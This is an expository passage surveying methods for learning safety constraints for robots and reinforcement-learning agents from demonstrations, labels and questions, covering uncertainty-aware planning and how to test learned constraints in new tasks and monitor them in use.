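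A long period without corrections is only weak evidence that the agent has learned θ. If the agent gets the same task every day, one correction may be enough for it to do that task perfectly, but it learns nothing more about what the person wants in other tasks.

### Learning from safety labels

A person who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to recognise unsafe behaviour. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) show an evaluator an agent's runs, divided into segments. The evaluator labels a segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe step. Every step then inherits its segment's label, and a classifier estimates the probability that a step is safe as

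(appearances in safe segments) / (appearances in all segments).

The method assigns a cost of 1 to any step if less than half of the segments containing it are safe. Suppose a harmless landing at the top of some stairs appears in 40 safe segments and in 60 that end in a fall. Only 40% of its segments are safe, so it becomes a spurious hazard. A truly unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so the method can't miss it if the labels are correct and cover every step. Shorter segments reduce the number of spurious hazards but require more labels.

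To save effort, the method shows the evaluator only those runs that contain enough states unlike the ones already labelled. The table compares agents trained with the learned cost to agents trained with the true cost, in the form "learned / true". Violations are the percentage of steps that break the constraint, except in the last row, which gives the total cost against a limit of 40.

| Task | Runs labelled | Labels per run | Reward | Violations or cost |
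|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, position limit | 890 | 1 | 36.4 / 45.3 | 1.9% / 0.4% |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,925 | 1 | 1,409 / 1,705 | 0.29% / 0.19% |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 4,113 | 1 | 2,113 / 2,787 | 0.06% / 0.42% |
| Point robot, obstacles | 7,892 | 1,000 | 24.7 / 26.2 | 35.1 / 34.2 |

The learned-cost figures are averages over six runs, while the true-cost figures come from the best run, so the comparison slightly understates the method's performance.

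The obstacle task needed a label for every step, about 7.9 million in total. At one label per second, a person would need three months without a break. In the experiments, a script with access to the true cost supplied the labels, so the results don't show whether people could realistically do the labeling or how their mistakes would affect the method.

Chirra and colleagues also transferred costs learned with the point robot to a four-legged robot, without asking for new labels. They left each robot's speed and acceleration out of the cost function's inputs. In the position task, the new robot earned 2.00 instead of the 2.69 it earned under the true cost, and had fewer violations. In the obstacle task, it earned 1.20 instead of 1.45 and stayed within the cost limit. This looks like slight over-conservatism, but the averages come from only three runs. The hazards and the task also stayed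 the same, so the test shows only that the cost transferred to a different body.

When the researchers kept only recent labels, the agent became too cautious. They suspect it forgot earlier labels and then avoided the places where new ones would have corrected it, as an agent with an overcautious cost critic does.

### Choosing the next demonstration

A learner can request the most informative demonstration instead of asking for labels. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) uses a Gaussian process, a model that estimates the constraint and its uncertainty at every point. The method samples several plausible constraints from the model and finds the most uncertain point on each one's boundary. It then picks a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path between them should touch the obstacle near that point, making the constraint active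 there.

The researchers compared this with random starts and goals. The table gives the share of test points that each method classified correctly as safe or unsafe:

| Simulated system and obstacle | Chosen demonstrations | Random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first shape | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle, second shape | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle, third shape | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass shape | 99.19% | 94.23% |

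For the third shape, the chosen demonstrations cut the errors from about 5% of points to less than 0.5%. Errors of both kinds fell, mostly near the boundaries. An optimiser generated the simulated demonstrations, and the learner knew that the demonstrator wanted a short path. A human with other preferences could mislead the learner.

The learner can also choose the environment, as in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. That study concerns rewards rather than constraints, but it examines which demonstrations help most with transfer. With 100 mazes available, a learner that chose its mazes did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through them did after 100. The active learner often chose mazes where the expert could not reach any goal and so wandered at random, which showed that no reachable place was better than another. Choosing brought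 no benefit when all the environments revealed the same information.

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* applies a similar idea to the learner's own exploration. It presents two algorithms that explore to reduce errors in the estimated costs, and it gives bounds on how many samples they need.

### When the answers mislead

An expert can share the robot's misconception. If the cleaners believe that every untaped tile is dry, they will tell the robot that an untaped spill is safe. In the earlier example, if the expert wrongly approves a forbidden route with probability e, the expected loss from asking becomes 1.8 + 9.2e. Asking is still better than avoiding the route if e is below about 24%. But if the expert approves every forbidden route, asking loses 11 on average, which is worse than taking the route without asking. Asking again doesn't help if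 the expert makes the same mistake each time.

Corrections have the same weakness. Amin and colleagues argue that an error the person fails to notice should not count as a mistake. That may be reasonable for preferences, but a gas leak is dangerous even if the person doesn't notice it.

The robot may also fail to ask. If it puts the chance of a prohibition at 1% when it is really 20%, it expects to lose 0.5 by going and 1.04 by asking, so it goes and loses 10 on average. The problem is worse if the hazard is missing from its model. In an example from *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), an agent dirties a rug by pushing a box over it because its model leaves out that side effect. Zhang and colleagues' robot is cautious about every unknown feature on a list, but the designer has to supply that list and the user has to understand the features on it.

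Better questions can't fully make up for a poor choice of environments either. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the error in a new environment has two parts, one of which shrinks with more demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, so no number of demonstrations in them can remove it.

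Even a correct answer may hold only in the context of the question. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who allows interior doors to stay open as long as the exterior doors are shut. If the robot records only "interior doors may stay open", it may leave one open while the front door is also open, and the cat can escape. Their main method assumes that permission for one feature does not depend on another. They suggest extending it with more specific questions, such as whether the robot may open a door if it closes it before finishing. This increases the number of possible questions, but the robot can safely assume that it must always close the door.

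A permission may also stop being valid when the robot moves to another building. Suppose each building independently has a 0.2 chance of forbidding a route, and the robot relies on a "yes" from the previous building. The new building still has a 0.2 chance of forbidding the route, so taking it without asking again loses 10 on average. Asking again reduces the average loss to 1.8.

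## Planning with a set of possible constraints

A robot may still be uncertain about what is forbidden after asking questions, or it may have nobody to ask. Most of the methods so far pick one constraint that fits the data and discard the rest, but a robot can instead keep every constraint that fits and plan with all of them.

Let F be the set of constraints θ that fit the data, and let c_θ(x) be positive where θ forbids position x. Together they divide the space into three parts:

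- **The guaranteed-safe set** contains every x with c_θ(x) ≤ 0 for all θ in F.
- **The guaranteed-unsafe set** contains every x with c_θ(x) > 0 for all θ in F.
- **The uncertain region** contains everything else, where some constraints in F forbid x and others allow it.

In the three-route example, where F contains "forbid A" and "forbid A and C", B is guaranteed safe, A is guaranteed unsafe and C is uncertain.

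### Crossing past an obstacle of unknown length

Suppose a stack of crates sticks out from a warehouse wall. One person took a different aisle, which made sense only if the stack reached at least 3 metres from the wall. Other people walked past it at 10 metres. The far edge is therefore between 3 and 10 metres from the wall, and the robot treats every position in that range as equally likely. The other aisle is now closed, so the robot has to pass the stack. If it crosses y metres from the wall, its chance of hitting the crates is (10 − y)/7.

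| How the robot chooses | Distance from the wall | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid only the guaranteed-unsafe set | Just over 3 m | Almost 100% |
| Use the average position of the edge | 6.5 m | 50% |
| Cross at 8 m | 8 m | 2/7, or 29% |
| Keep the risk to 5% | 9.65 m | 5% |
| Stay in the guaranteed-safe set | 10 m | 0% |

The risk of 2/7 reflects what the robot knows about where the stack ends, not how often it would hit the crates on repeated trips. Crossing at 8 metres, the robot would hit a stack that ends at 9 metres every time and would never hit one that ends at 5. New information can change the risk. If a sensor shows that the stack ends before 6 metres, crossing at 8 becomes safe, and a 5% risk limit allows crossing at 5.85.

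The second row of the table shows why averaging the possible constraints works poorly. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) notes that enforcing a constraint only at the average of the uncertain values does not control the probability of breaking it. One of its alternatives samples the unknown values, keeps enough samples to cover a chosen probability, and requires the plan to satisfy the constraint for every sample kept. The plan depends on which samples are dropped. With 100 sampled edges, dropping the five furthest from the wall lets the robot cross at about 9.65 metres, but dropping the five nearest means it must cross at about 10 metres.

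### Extracting every consistent constraint

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, turn this idea into a full method. The method assumes that the forbidden region is a union of boxes and that each demonstration is at least locally optimal, meaning no small change would improve it. Like their 2018 method, it is given the dynamics and what the demonstrator was trying to minimise.

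The stack of crates has one unknown, so F is the interval from 3 to 10 metres. A box in three dimensions has six unknowns, the positions of its six faces. The algorithm finds the largest set of ranges, one for each face, such that every combination of positions within them satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for all the demonstrations. It removes this block of solutions, finds the next largest, and continues until none are left. Chou and colleagues prove that for unions of boxes the search ends after finitely many rounds and finds every consistent constraint.

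The method then turns F into a belief, which gives each constraint a probability. It treats a demonstration as equally likely under every constraint that makes it locally optimal, and as impossible under the others. The demonstrations therefore only rule out constraints, and the remaining constraints keep their previous relative probabilities, which are usually equal.

The robot then looks for a plan that satisfies

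Pr(plan is safe) ≥ 1 − ε,

where the left side is the total probability of the constraints that allow the plan, and ε is the risk limit. If the aim is to have as few violations as possible, the planner searches for the smallest ε that any plan can achieve. If the aim is a low cost on the way to the goal, it minimises the plan's cost divided by its probability of being safe.

Minimising that ratio does not limit the risk. Suppose crossing y metres from the wall uses y² units of energy. The ratio is 100 at 10 metres, 89.6 at 8 metres and lowest at 6 metres, where it is 84. The robot therefore tries 6 metres, even though the crates block that path with probability 4/7. This is sensible if the robot can see the crates in time to go round them, but not if it detects them by hitting them.

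As the robot moves, each sensor reading eliminates more constraints, and the robot replans if its current plan no longer looks safe or efficient. Readings can be vague, as when a contact sensor shows only that some part of the arm has touched something. The method then keeps every constraint that forbids at least one of the possible contact points. In simple cases, the robot can work out its alternative plans before it starts moving.

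### Results with an arm and a quadrotor

Chou and colleagues ran three main tests, each with a new start and goal. In each, an optimistic planner tried efficient routes through uncertain space and replanned when it found them blocked.

| Test and measure | Planning with the belief | Optimistic planner | Other comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with a payload: average violations | 0.54 | 9.10 | 1.30, satisfying sampled constraints |
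| Arm near a shelf: joint movement in radians | 8.19 | 143.31 | 18.24, without the demonstrations |
| Quadrotor in a maze: average control effort | 1.28 | 5.51 | 6.29, staying in the guaranteed-safe set |

In the payload test, one demonstration did not establish how far an obstacle extended sideways or how much thrust the quadrotor could use with a load of unknown weight. No plan could satisfy every possible constraint within the 30 time steps allowed. The quadrotor first tried to fly over every possible obstacle, at some risk of exceeding its thrust limit, and had backup plans to go around if that failed. The comparison method in the last column sampled constraints and enforced them until no plan could satisfy another.

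The maze test measures over-conservatism most clearly. Five demonstrations revealed five obstacles but little about their size, and the quadrotor could sense up to two metres around it. The planner that stayed in the guaranteed-safe set used almost five times as much control effort as the one that used the belief. The belief-based planner also had a rule against entering any state from which a collision would be unavoidable, so its lower effort in this test did not depend on hitting obstacles.

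The quadrotor tests favoured the planner because Chou and colleagues drew the true constraints at random from F, with the same probabilities that the planner assumed. Planning can also be slow, taking between 5 and 20 minutes for the arm.

### Bayesian constraint inference

The method of Chou and colleagues either keeps a constraint or eliminates it. A noisily optimal expert provides weaker evidence, because almost any behaviour is possible under almost any constraint that allows it. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use Bayes' rule to calculate a probability for each constraint:

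P(C | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | C) × P(C).

The last factor is the prior, the probability of the constraint C before any demonstrations. As Liu and colleagues explain, the method starts with a prior that favours no particular constraint. It then samples candidates, each a set of forbidden states and a penalty for entering them, and calculates how likely the expert's actions would be under each one. The samples approximate the posterior, the distribution on the left of the formula.

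In the three-route example, if routes A and C each have a 50% prior probability of being forbidden, ten demonstrations of route B with β = 1 raise that probability to more than 99.999% for A but only to 55% for C. The single most probable constraint still forbids both routes, but the posterior shows that the demonstrations provide almost no evidence that C is forbidden.

Papadimitriou and colleagues report that their method produces more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods. It can also learn from fragments of runs and from imperfect demonstrations. Liu and colleagues note that it mainly suits problems with a limited number of discrete states, because sampling sets of forbidden states becomes intractable in continuous spaces. VICRL avoids this problem by training a network to output a probability distribution over how permissible each action is. Qiu and colleagues'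 Gaussian process also works in continuous spaces.

### Separating randomness from lack of data

A robot may be unable to predict whether an action is safe because its wheels sometimes slip, or because its demonstrations don't include the action. More demonstrations can help fill that gap but don't stop the wheels from slipping. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) presents a method called UAICRL that handles these two sources of uncertainty separately.

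To account for randomness in the environment, the method predicts the distribution of future costs and limits the conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Suppose one route always has a cost of 0.1, while another has a cost of 2 in 5% of runs and zero in the rest. Both average 0.1 over all runs, but over the worst quarter of runs the first still averages 0.1 and the second averages 0.4. A limit of 0.2 therefore allows only the first route.

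Because data is limited, the method trains the constraint network with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, so that it can compare the predictions of many slightly different versions. Two generators also add artificial runs to the training data. One imitates the expert's runs and labels its output as permitted, and the other imitates the agent's runs and labels its output as forbidden. These runs are meant to make predictions more reliable in situations that the recordings don't cover.

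Xu and Liu tested the method on three grids where a random action replaced the agent's own 1% of the time. The table gives the share of runs with a violation, then the average reward collected before any violation:

| Grid | Anwar and colleagues' method | VICRL | UAICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53% / 0.24 | 35% / 0.54 | 13% / 0.65 |
| Second | 33% / 0.53 | 33% / 0.31 | 9% / 0.68 |
| Third | 63% / 0.03 | 45% / 0.05 | 34% / 0.36 |

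UAICRL improved safety and reward, but it still broke the constraint in a third of runs on the last grid. In another test, Xu and Liu gave the agents the true constraint to isolate the effect of the risk measure. Limiting the worst outcomes reduced violations in most cases, but sometimes made the agent too cautious to collect rewards efficiently. On one of the grids, the artificial runs helped remove spurious hazards that Anwar and colleagues' method had learned.

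If nobody has walked behind the fridge, an artificial run that goes there and is labelled "permitted" reflects only the generator's guess, not an observation. That guess may remove a spurious hazard or hide a real one. None of these tests transferred the learned constraint to a different task, where such guesses would be harder to make.

### Choosing a level of confidence

In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) let the user choose how cautious the constraint should be by setting a confidence level λ. Their method then looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability λ. For the crates, a 70% level would put the assumed end of the stack at 7.9 metres, and a 95% level would put it at 9.65 metres.

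The method compares each new run with all the demonstrations and estimates a probability distribution for how acceptable the run is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then scores the run using a low percentile of this distribution instead of the average. If the estimate starts from a uniform distribution and the run closely resembles one safe demonstration, the average is 0.67, but the 10th percentile, which the true value exceeds with 90% confidence, is 0.32. If the run resembles nine safe demonstrations, the two values are 0.91 and 0.79. More similar safe demonstrations therefore loosen the constraint without lowering the confidence level.

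Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues ran every experiment 50 times. At 70% confidence, the share of runs with a violation fell below 30% in four of five simulated robot tasks. It stayed higher in the fifth, a pendulum task in which every method performed poorly. On a simulated two-legged walker, raising the confidence level in steps from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. With confidence fixed at 80%, going from 100 to 300 demonstrations increased the reward. A user can therefore tell whether poor performance comes from too few demonstrations and, if so, collect more.

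A violation rate below 30% is consistent with 70% confidence but isn't a direct test of it. The confidence level is about whether the learned constraint is strict enough, while the violation rate also depends on how well the agent obeys the learned constraint and whether breaking the true one would increase its reward. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee the policy will never violate the true constraint.

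Some risk limits, like Kim and colleagues' guarantee for new tasks, hold only on average. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026), a robot has only an approximate model of its own movement and must meet a required success rate averaged over planning problems drawn from one distribution.

### When almost nothing is guaranteed safe

Staying in the guaranteed-safe set prevents missed dangers if the true constraint is in F. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the same kind of worst-case planning for uncertain rewards, and it has the same drawback here. Chou and colleagues warn that the guaranteed-safe set can be tiny or split into disconnected pieces. In a cluttered home, for instance, the demonstrations would have to activate every one of the many constraints before a new path for a robot arm could be guaranteed safe.

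A limit on risk gives the robot more room than a guarantee of safety does, but only slightly more when there are many independent uncertainties. If the robot passes 20 separate stacks and accepts a 5% risk of hitting each one, it has a 64% chance of hitting at least one. To keep the risk of the whole trip to 5%, it can accept only about 0.26% at each stack, so it has to cross at 9.98 metres instead of 9.65.

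### How the prior settles what the data leave open

Where the demonstrations provide no evidence, the posterior is the same as the prior. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives an example in which whole ranges of parameter values lead to the same decisions. With a uniform prior, the posterior is flat within each range, however many samples the algorithm draws.

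An informed prior can greatly change the robot's behaviour. Suppose that in the old warehouse, nine stacks out of ten ended between 3 and 5 metres, and the rest between 5 and 10. With this prior, the risk of crossing at 8 metres falls from 29% to 4%, which is within the 5% limit. If stacks in the new warehouse tend to end further out, the robot underestimates the risk, even though its calculations are correct and its demonstrations accurate.

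Route C shows the same dependence, along with an effect of the assumed expert model. The figures below again use β = 1:

| Prior probability that C is forbidden | After 10 demonstrations of B | After 100 demonstrations of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 6% |
| 10% | 12% | 41% |
| 50% | 55% | 86% |
| 90% | 92% | 98% |

If A and B are closed in the target task, a robot with a 5% risk limit takes C after ten demonstrations if its prior probability that C is banned was 1%, and stays put if it was 10%. More demonstrations of B make the robot more likely to avoid C. Under its model, an expert free to take C would do so about once in 56 runs, so a hundred runs without it count as evidence of a ban. With β = 2, which describes a more consistent expert, the same hundred runs would raise a 50% prior to only 51%. A robot that underestimates how consistent the expert is can therefore become confident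 in a spurious hazard.

A prior can also include useful knowledge that the demonstrations lack. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024), the designer specifies a prior over the cost of exploring states that the expert never visited, and the agent weighs that cost against the possible benefit. This makes the assumption about cost explicit, but the designer still has to choose it.

### Hazards outside the set

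Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a constraint with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the robot observes. Suppose there is an open pit 12 metres from the wall, and the robot considers only constraints that consist of a single stack of crates. Every constraint in F marks the pit as safe, so the pit lies in the guaranteed-safe set, and the robot may drive into it with a calculated risk of zero. Similarly, in the tape example, if every rule the robot considers refers to tape, all of them can classify an untaped spill as harmless.

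Sometimes the data show that the true constraint is missing from the set. In the arm experiment, the robot assumed that the shelf was a single box, then bumped into a second one. No single box was consistent with the demonstrations, the free space the robot had crossed and the new contact. The method detected the contradiction, added a second box to its model and planned a wider path. But it learned of the second box from a collision. This is acceptable for an arm that can stop on contact, but a robot at the edge of a pit would discover its error too late.

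Considering more kinds of constraint from the start reduces this danger but shrinks the guaranteed-safe set. For example, if the robot with the crates allows for a second stack of any size, it can no longer conclude from people walking past at 10 metres that the floor beyond them is clear. Only the line they walked along is still guaranteed safe.

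## Testing a learned constraint in a new task

The robot arm that bumped into an unexpected box could stop and plan again. For a robot near an open pit, the designer has to find such errors in advance, by trying the constraint in new tasks where a violation does little harm, for example in a simulator. A test can follow these steps:

| Step | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Hold out whole tasks | Spurious hazards and missed dangers that had no effect in the source task |
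| Measure violations and reward together | Over-conservatism behind a low violation rate, or missed dangers behind a high reward |
| Compare with an agent given the true constraint and one given none | Whether the learned constraint caused the spurious caution or the violations |
| Change one feature at a time | Which feature leads to a spurious hazard or a missed danger |
| Calculate the violation rate that the results still allow | How common missed dangers could be, even if none appeared |
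| Keep monitoring in use | Missed dangers that the tests did not include, and spurious hazards if someone reviews blocked actions |

### Holding out whole tasks

Suppose a designer has recordings of 1,000 errands in ten buildings. If the designer sets aside 100 errands at random for testing, all ten buildings will probably still appear in the training data, and a rule such as "avoid tape" will pass the test. Setting aside two whole buildings is more likely to expose the mistake.

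*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that a test in the source task can miss errors in a learned constraint. On four 7-by-7 grids, three of the four methods it tested learned policies that closely matched the expert's. Yet in most settings, the inferred constraints forbade more cells than the true ones did. A new goal could easily require the agent to enter one of the wrongly forbidden cells.

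Even a correct cost function doesn't guarantee safe behaviour in a new task. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight algorithms to recommend insulin and meals to simulated people with diabetes. They trained each policy on one patient and tested it on others. For seven algorithms, the share of time with blood glucose in the target range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth improved, but only from 37% to 39%, so a small change between tasks doesn't show that a policy is good.

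### Reading violations and reward together

The benchmark also tested the four methods on simulated robots with position limits and on a simulated car with a speed limit. The table gives the share of runs with a violation, then the average reward from violation-free behaviour. Anwar and colleagues used the adversarial method and the classifier as the two comparison methods in their transfer experiment.

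| Environment | Adversarial | Classifier | Anwar and colleagues' method | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% / 3,478 | 47% / 870 | 40% / 3,025 | 0% / 3,806 |
| Ant | 0% / 7,214 | 0% / 11,956 | 0% / 8,546 | 2% / 13,670 |
| Pendulum | 100% / 0.85 | 58% / 5.73 | 73% / 1.02 | 39% / 6.64 |
| Walker | 0% / 28 | 0% / 49 | 19% / 127 | 7% / 93 |
| Swimmer | 42% / 578 | 84% / 142 | 88% / 64 | 59% / 191 |
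| Highway car | 14% / −19 | 33% / −0.3 | 31% / 1.0 | 24% / −0.9 |

The adversarial method did very well at avoiding violations on the half-cheetah, ant and walker. On the ant, however, the classifier also had no violations and earned about two-thirds more reward. On the highway, the adversarial method's car broke the speed limit least often but ran off the road significantly more often than the other cars.

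The same method violated the constraint in every run of the pendulum task, where the reward strongly favours moving towards the forbidden side. Its average violation rate across the five robots is 28%, but this average is not representative of its behaviour on any of them. A designer who tested only the first two robots would have had no warning of the third result.

Reward alone can mislead too. On the walker, Anwar and colleagues' method earned the most, but it broke the constraint in 19% of runs.

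The benchmark defines its reward measure in two different ways, as the reward collected before any violation and as the reward from runs without a violation. A run that earns 90 units and then breaks the constraint adds 90 to the first measure and nothing to the second. The adversarial method's score of 0.85 on the pendulum only makes sense under the first definition, because the method had no violation-free runs there.

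*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) combines safety and usefulness in a single measure. An episode fails if the agent misses its goal or exceeds the cost limit, so a "safe but useless" policy can't score well. The designer also needs a separate count of each kind of failure, because if two robots each fail in 20 of 100 episodes, one may have stood still 20 times while the other hit somebody 20 times.

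### Comparing with the true constraint and with none

An agent given the true constraint shows what is achievable in the new task. In the mazes that Zhang and colleagues used to test counterfactual KKT, they also gave the true constraint to the planner. These are the results for one maze, from 20 starting points:

| Method | Time steps in violation | Starts from which it reached the goal | Reward |
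|---|---|---|---|
| True constraint | 3.2% | 19.0 | −70.2 |
| Counterfactual KKT | 8.5% | 17.7 | −68.5 |
| ICSDICE | 20.0% | 18.3 | −63.4 |
| IQ-Learn, which imitates the expert without an explicit constraint | 0.1% | 5.0 | −106.5 |

The planner with the true constraint still had violations because its controller sometimes cut corners along the route. Some of the violations under the learned constraints probably have the same cause. Both learned constraints also led to more reward than the true one. This suggests that they missed some dangers, because a route through forbidden ground can be shorter. IQ-Learn had almost no violations but seldom reached the goal, so its low violation count is weak evidence that it could do the task safely.

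If neither the agent with the learned constraint nor an agent with no constraint causes violations, the test provides no evidence that the constraint prevents harm. If the unconstrained agent is just as safe and earns more reward, the transfer was negative.

The benchmark's designers used both comparisons to choose their driving limits. They rejected a minimum gap of 60 metres because even an agent that knew the limit often drove off the road to keep its distance. They also rejected a speed limit of 35 metres per second because the car was already going faster at the start of many recordings. With either limit, a perfectly learned constraint could have looked like a failure.

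Perhaps nobody knows the full true constraint for a real building. The designer can still make this comparison in simulated tasks, or ask people to mark the hazards in a few held-out buildings.

### Logical constraints in newly generated environments

In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) tested learned constraints in environments that differed considerably from the source tasks. Their method, inverse logic-constraint learning, infers rules about the order of events, such as "always avoid red areas, and avoid blue ones until you reach a green one". It uses Kim and colleagues' constraint game, but the constraint player searches for a logical formula by repeatedly combining and altering the best ones found so far.

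| Task | Demonstrations | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate among coloured areas, with two different rules | 20 for each rule | Ten, with new areas in a workspace 1.5 times as large |
| Wipe a surface | 100 | Four, with wavy surfaces |
| Put a peg into a shallow hole | 100, with the hole tilted by up to 10° | Four, with the hole tilted by 45° or 90° either way |

In each new environment, the researchers trained a new policy under the learned constraint and ran it 1,000 times. They compared ILCL with three constraint-learning methods (Anwar et al., Jang et al., and Kim et al.) and two imitation methods that divide a task into stages (Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL).

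ILCL had the lowest violation rates in both the training and the new environments. Its highest rate in the training environments was 32.5%, but its rate for the peg task rose to 63.3% in the new ones. The other methods all exceeded 85.9% in the new environments, except Hier-AIRL in the wiping task. Its violation rate there was modest, but its agent often got stuck at the start and earned little reward.

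The 63.3% violation rate reflects more than errors in the learned constraint. A single bad time step made a whole run count as a violation, and the average violation was very slight. The training algorithm also enforced the learned constraint only approximately, so the policies sometimes broke it.

To separate these effects, Cho and colleagues examined runs that fully obeyed the learned rule. In an example from each task, these runs broke the true rule 1.3% and 18.5% of the time for the two navigation rules, 0% for wiping and 11.2% for the peg. These violations are dangers that the learned constraint itself missed. The much lower figure for the peg suggests that most of its violations came from policies that broke the learned rule.

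The comparison with the other constraint-learning methods favours ILCL, because those methods evaluate each step separately and can't express rules about order. Their high violation rates may therefore come more from lacking suitable rules than from failing to transfer good ones. Every method also received the features that appeared in the true rules, so the test is a poor measure of whether the methods rely on incidental features.

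### Changing one feature at a time

If a constraint fails in a new building, the cause may be hard to identify because the floors, lighting and cleaning routine all differ. The designer can instead change one thing in a familiar scene. Removing the tape from a spill can reveal a missed danger, and taping a dry tile can reveal a spurious hazard. With a learned cost function, the designer can often run these tests without moving the robot, by comparing the costs of two images that differ only in the tape.

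Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, partly automate such tests to detect causal confusion in a trained policy:

1. Find the critical states, where the policy expects more future reward than in any state it could reach next. The agent is usually about to finish part of its task there.
2. Change one feature of a critical state at a time, and keep the resulting states that the agent rarely or never met before.
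3. Train a network that can act on different subsets of the features, as de Haan and colleagues did.
4. Run the original policy and the alternatives for a few steps from each changed state. Flag the critical state if an alternative does much better.

The alternatives are needed because a change can make the task impossible. Every policy then fails, so the failure is not evidence of a false association.

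Gajcin and Dusparic tested ReCCoVER on two simulated tasks in which they had deliberately trained policies to rely on the wrong feature. In the first, a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid had to take passengers to their destinations. A description of the passenger usually matched the destination, and the policy used the description instead of the destination. ReCCoVER examined 16 critical states, with about nine changes to each. It flagged the four drop-off points, where the destination matters, and none of the pick-up states.

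In the second task, a car followed another vehicle towards a traffic light. The policy ignored the light and copied the vehicle ahead. ReCCoVER flagged one of the two critical states, because the policy drove through a red light when the vehicle ahead did. The researchers retrained the policy to rely on the light when the car was at a red light. Removing the other vehicle from the policy's input instead would have been unsafe, because the car needs to avoid hitting it. After this retraining and similar retraining in the taxi task, ReCCoVER flagged no states in either task.

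These results show that the method can find a planted fault in tasks with only five or six features. The researchers also searched only a few useful subsets of features and worked out by hand which situations the flagged states represented. Testing only critical states is too narrow for a safety constraint, because a missed danger can lie anywhere on the way to a reward. The designer should also test states on both sides of the learned boundary.

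A test that changes one feature at a time can miss dangers that arise only from a combination of features, such as the cat escaping when both doors are open.

### What a test without violations proves

Suppose the robot completes 100 independent episodes without a violation. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

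p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

For n episodes, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend 3/n to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

| Independent episodes without a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
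| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A rate of 3% would mean about 30 violations in 1,000 errands. If the robot had one violation in the 100 test episodes, the limit would rise to 4.7%. GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives exact limits for any number of failures.

The episodes must also be independent, so GS and colleagues reset the simulator each time and draw a new starting state and new random disturbances. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that trials with real robots may be correlated because they share equipment or operators, or come from continuous operation. Suppose the 100 episodes consist of ten in each of ten randomly chosen buildings, and a hidden danger affects either every episode in a building or none. The test then amounts to ten independent trials, and as many as 26% of buildings could contain the danger.

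The limit applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. If five of the 100 episodes took place on wet floors, the violation rate on wet floors could be as high as 45%. If none did, the test sets no limit on that rate. To lower the limit to 3%, the designer would need 100 violation-free episodes on wet floors.

Over-conservatism can be just as hard to detect in a small test. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials of each policy, at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

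### Monitoring in use

Conditions can change after the tests, for example if the robot gets new wheels or the cleaners start using a different floor polish. A record of violations and near misses reveals missed dangers but not spurious hazards, so the robot should also record each action the constraint blocks. Somebody can then check a random sample of these. If the constraint has blocked the same doorway 40 times, one inspection may be enough to show that the doorway is safe.

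*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts failures from how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and how uncertain its policy is about what to do. The monitor raises an alarm only when both measures are high, and it predicted 91% of failures. Raising an alarm when either measure is high can catch more failures sooner, but it also causes more false alarms. Neither version is likely to help with the clear ice in the cold store.

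A monitor can also intervene. Kwon and colleagues added a shield that predicts a patient's blood glucose after each likely recommendation and discourages those that would push it out of a safe range. For two of the algorithms, this increased the time in range by about 14 percentage points in simulated patients with type 2 diabetes. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made things worse. It gave too much insulin for high glucose, then recommended food for the resulting low glucose, which started the cycle again. Kwon and colleagues warn that their shield's predictions may fail after an unannounced meal or during acute stress.
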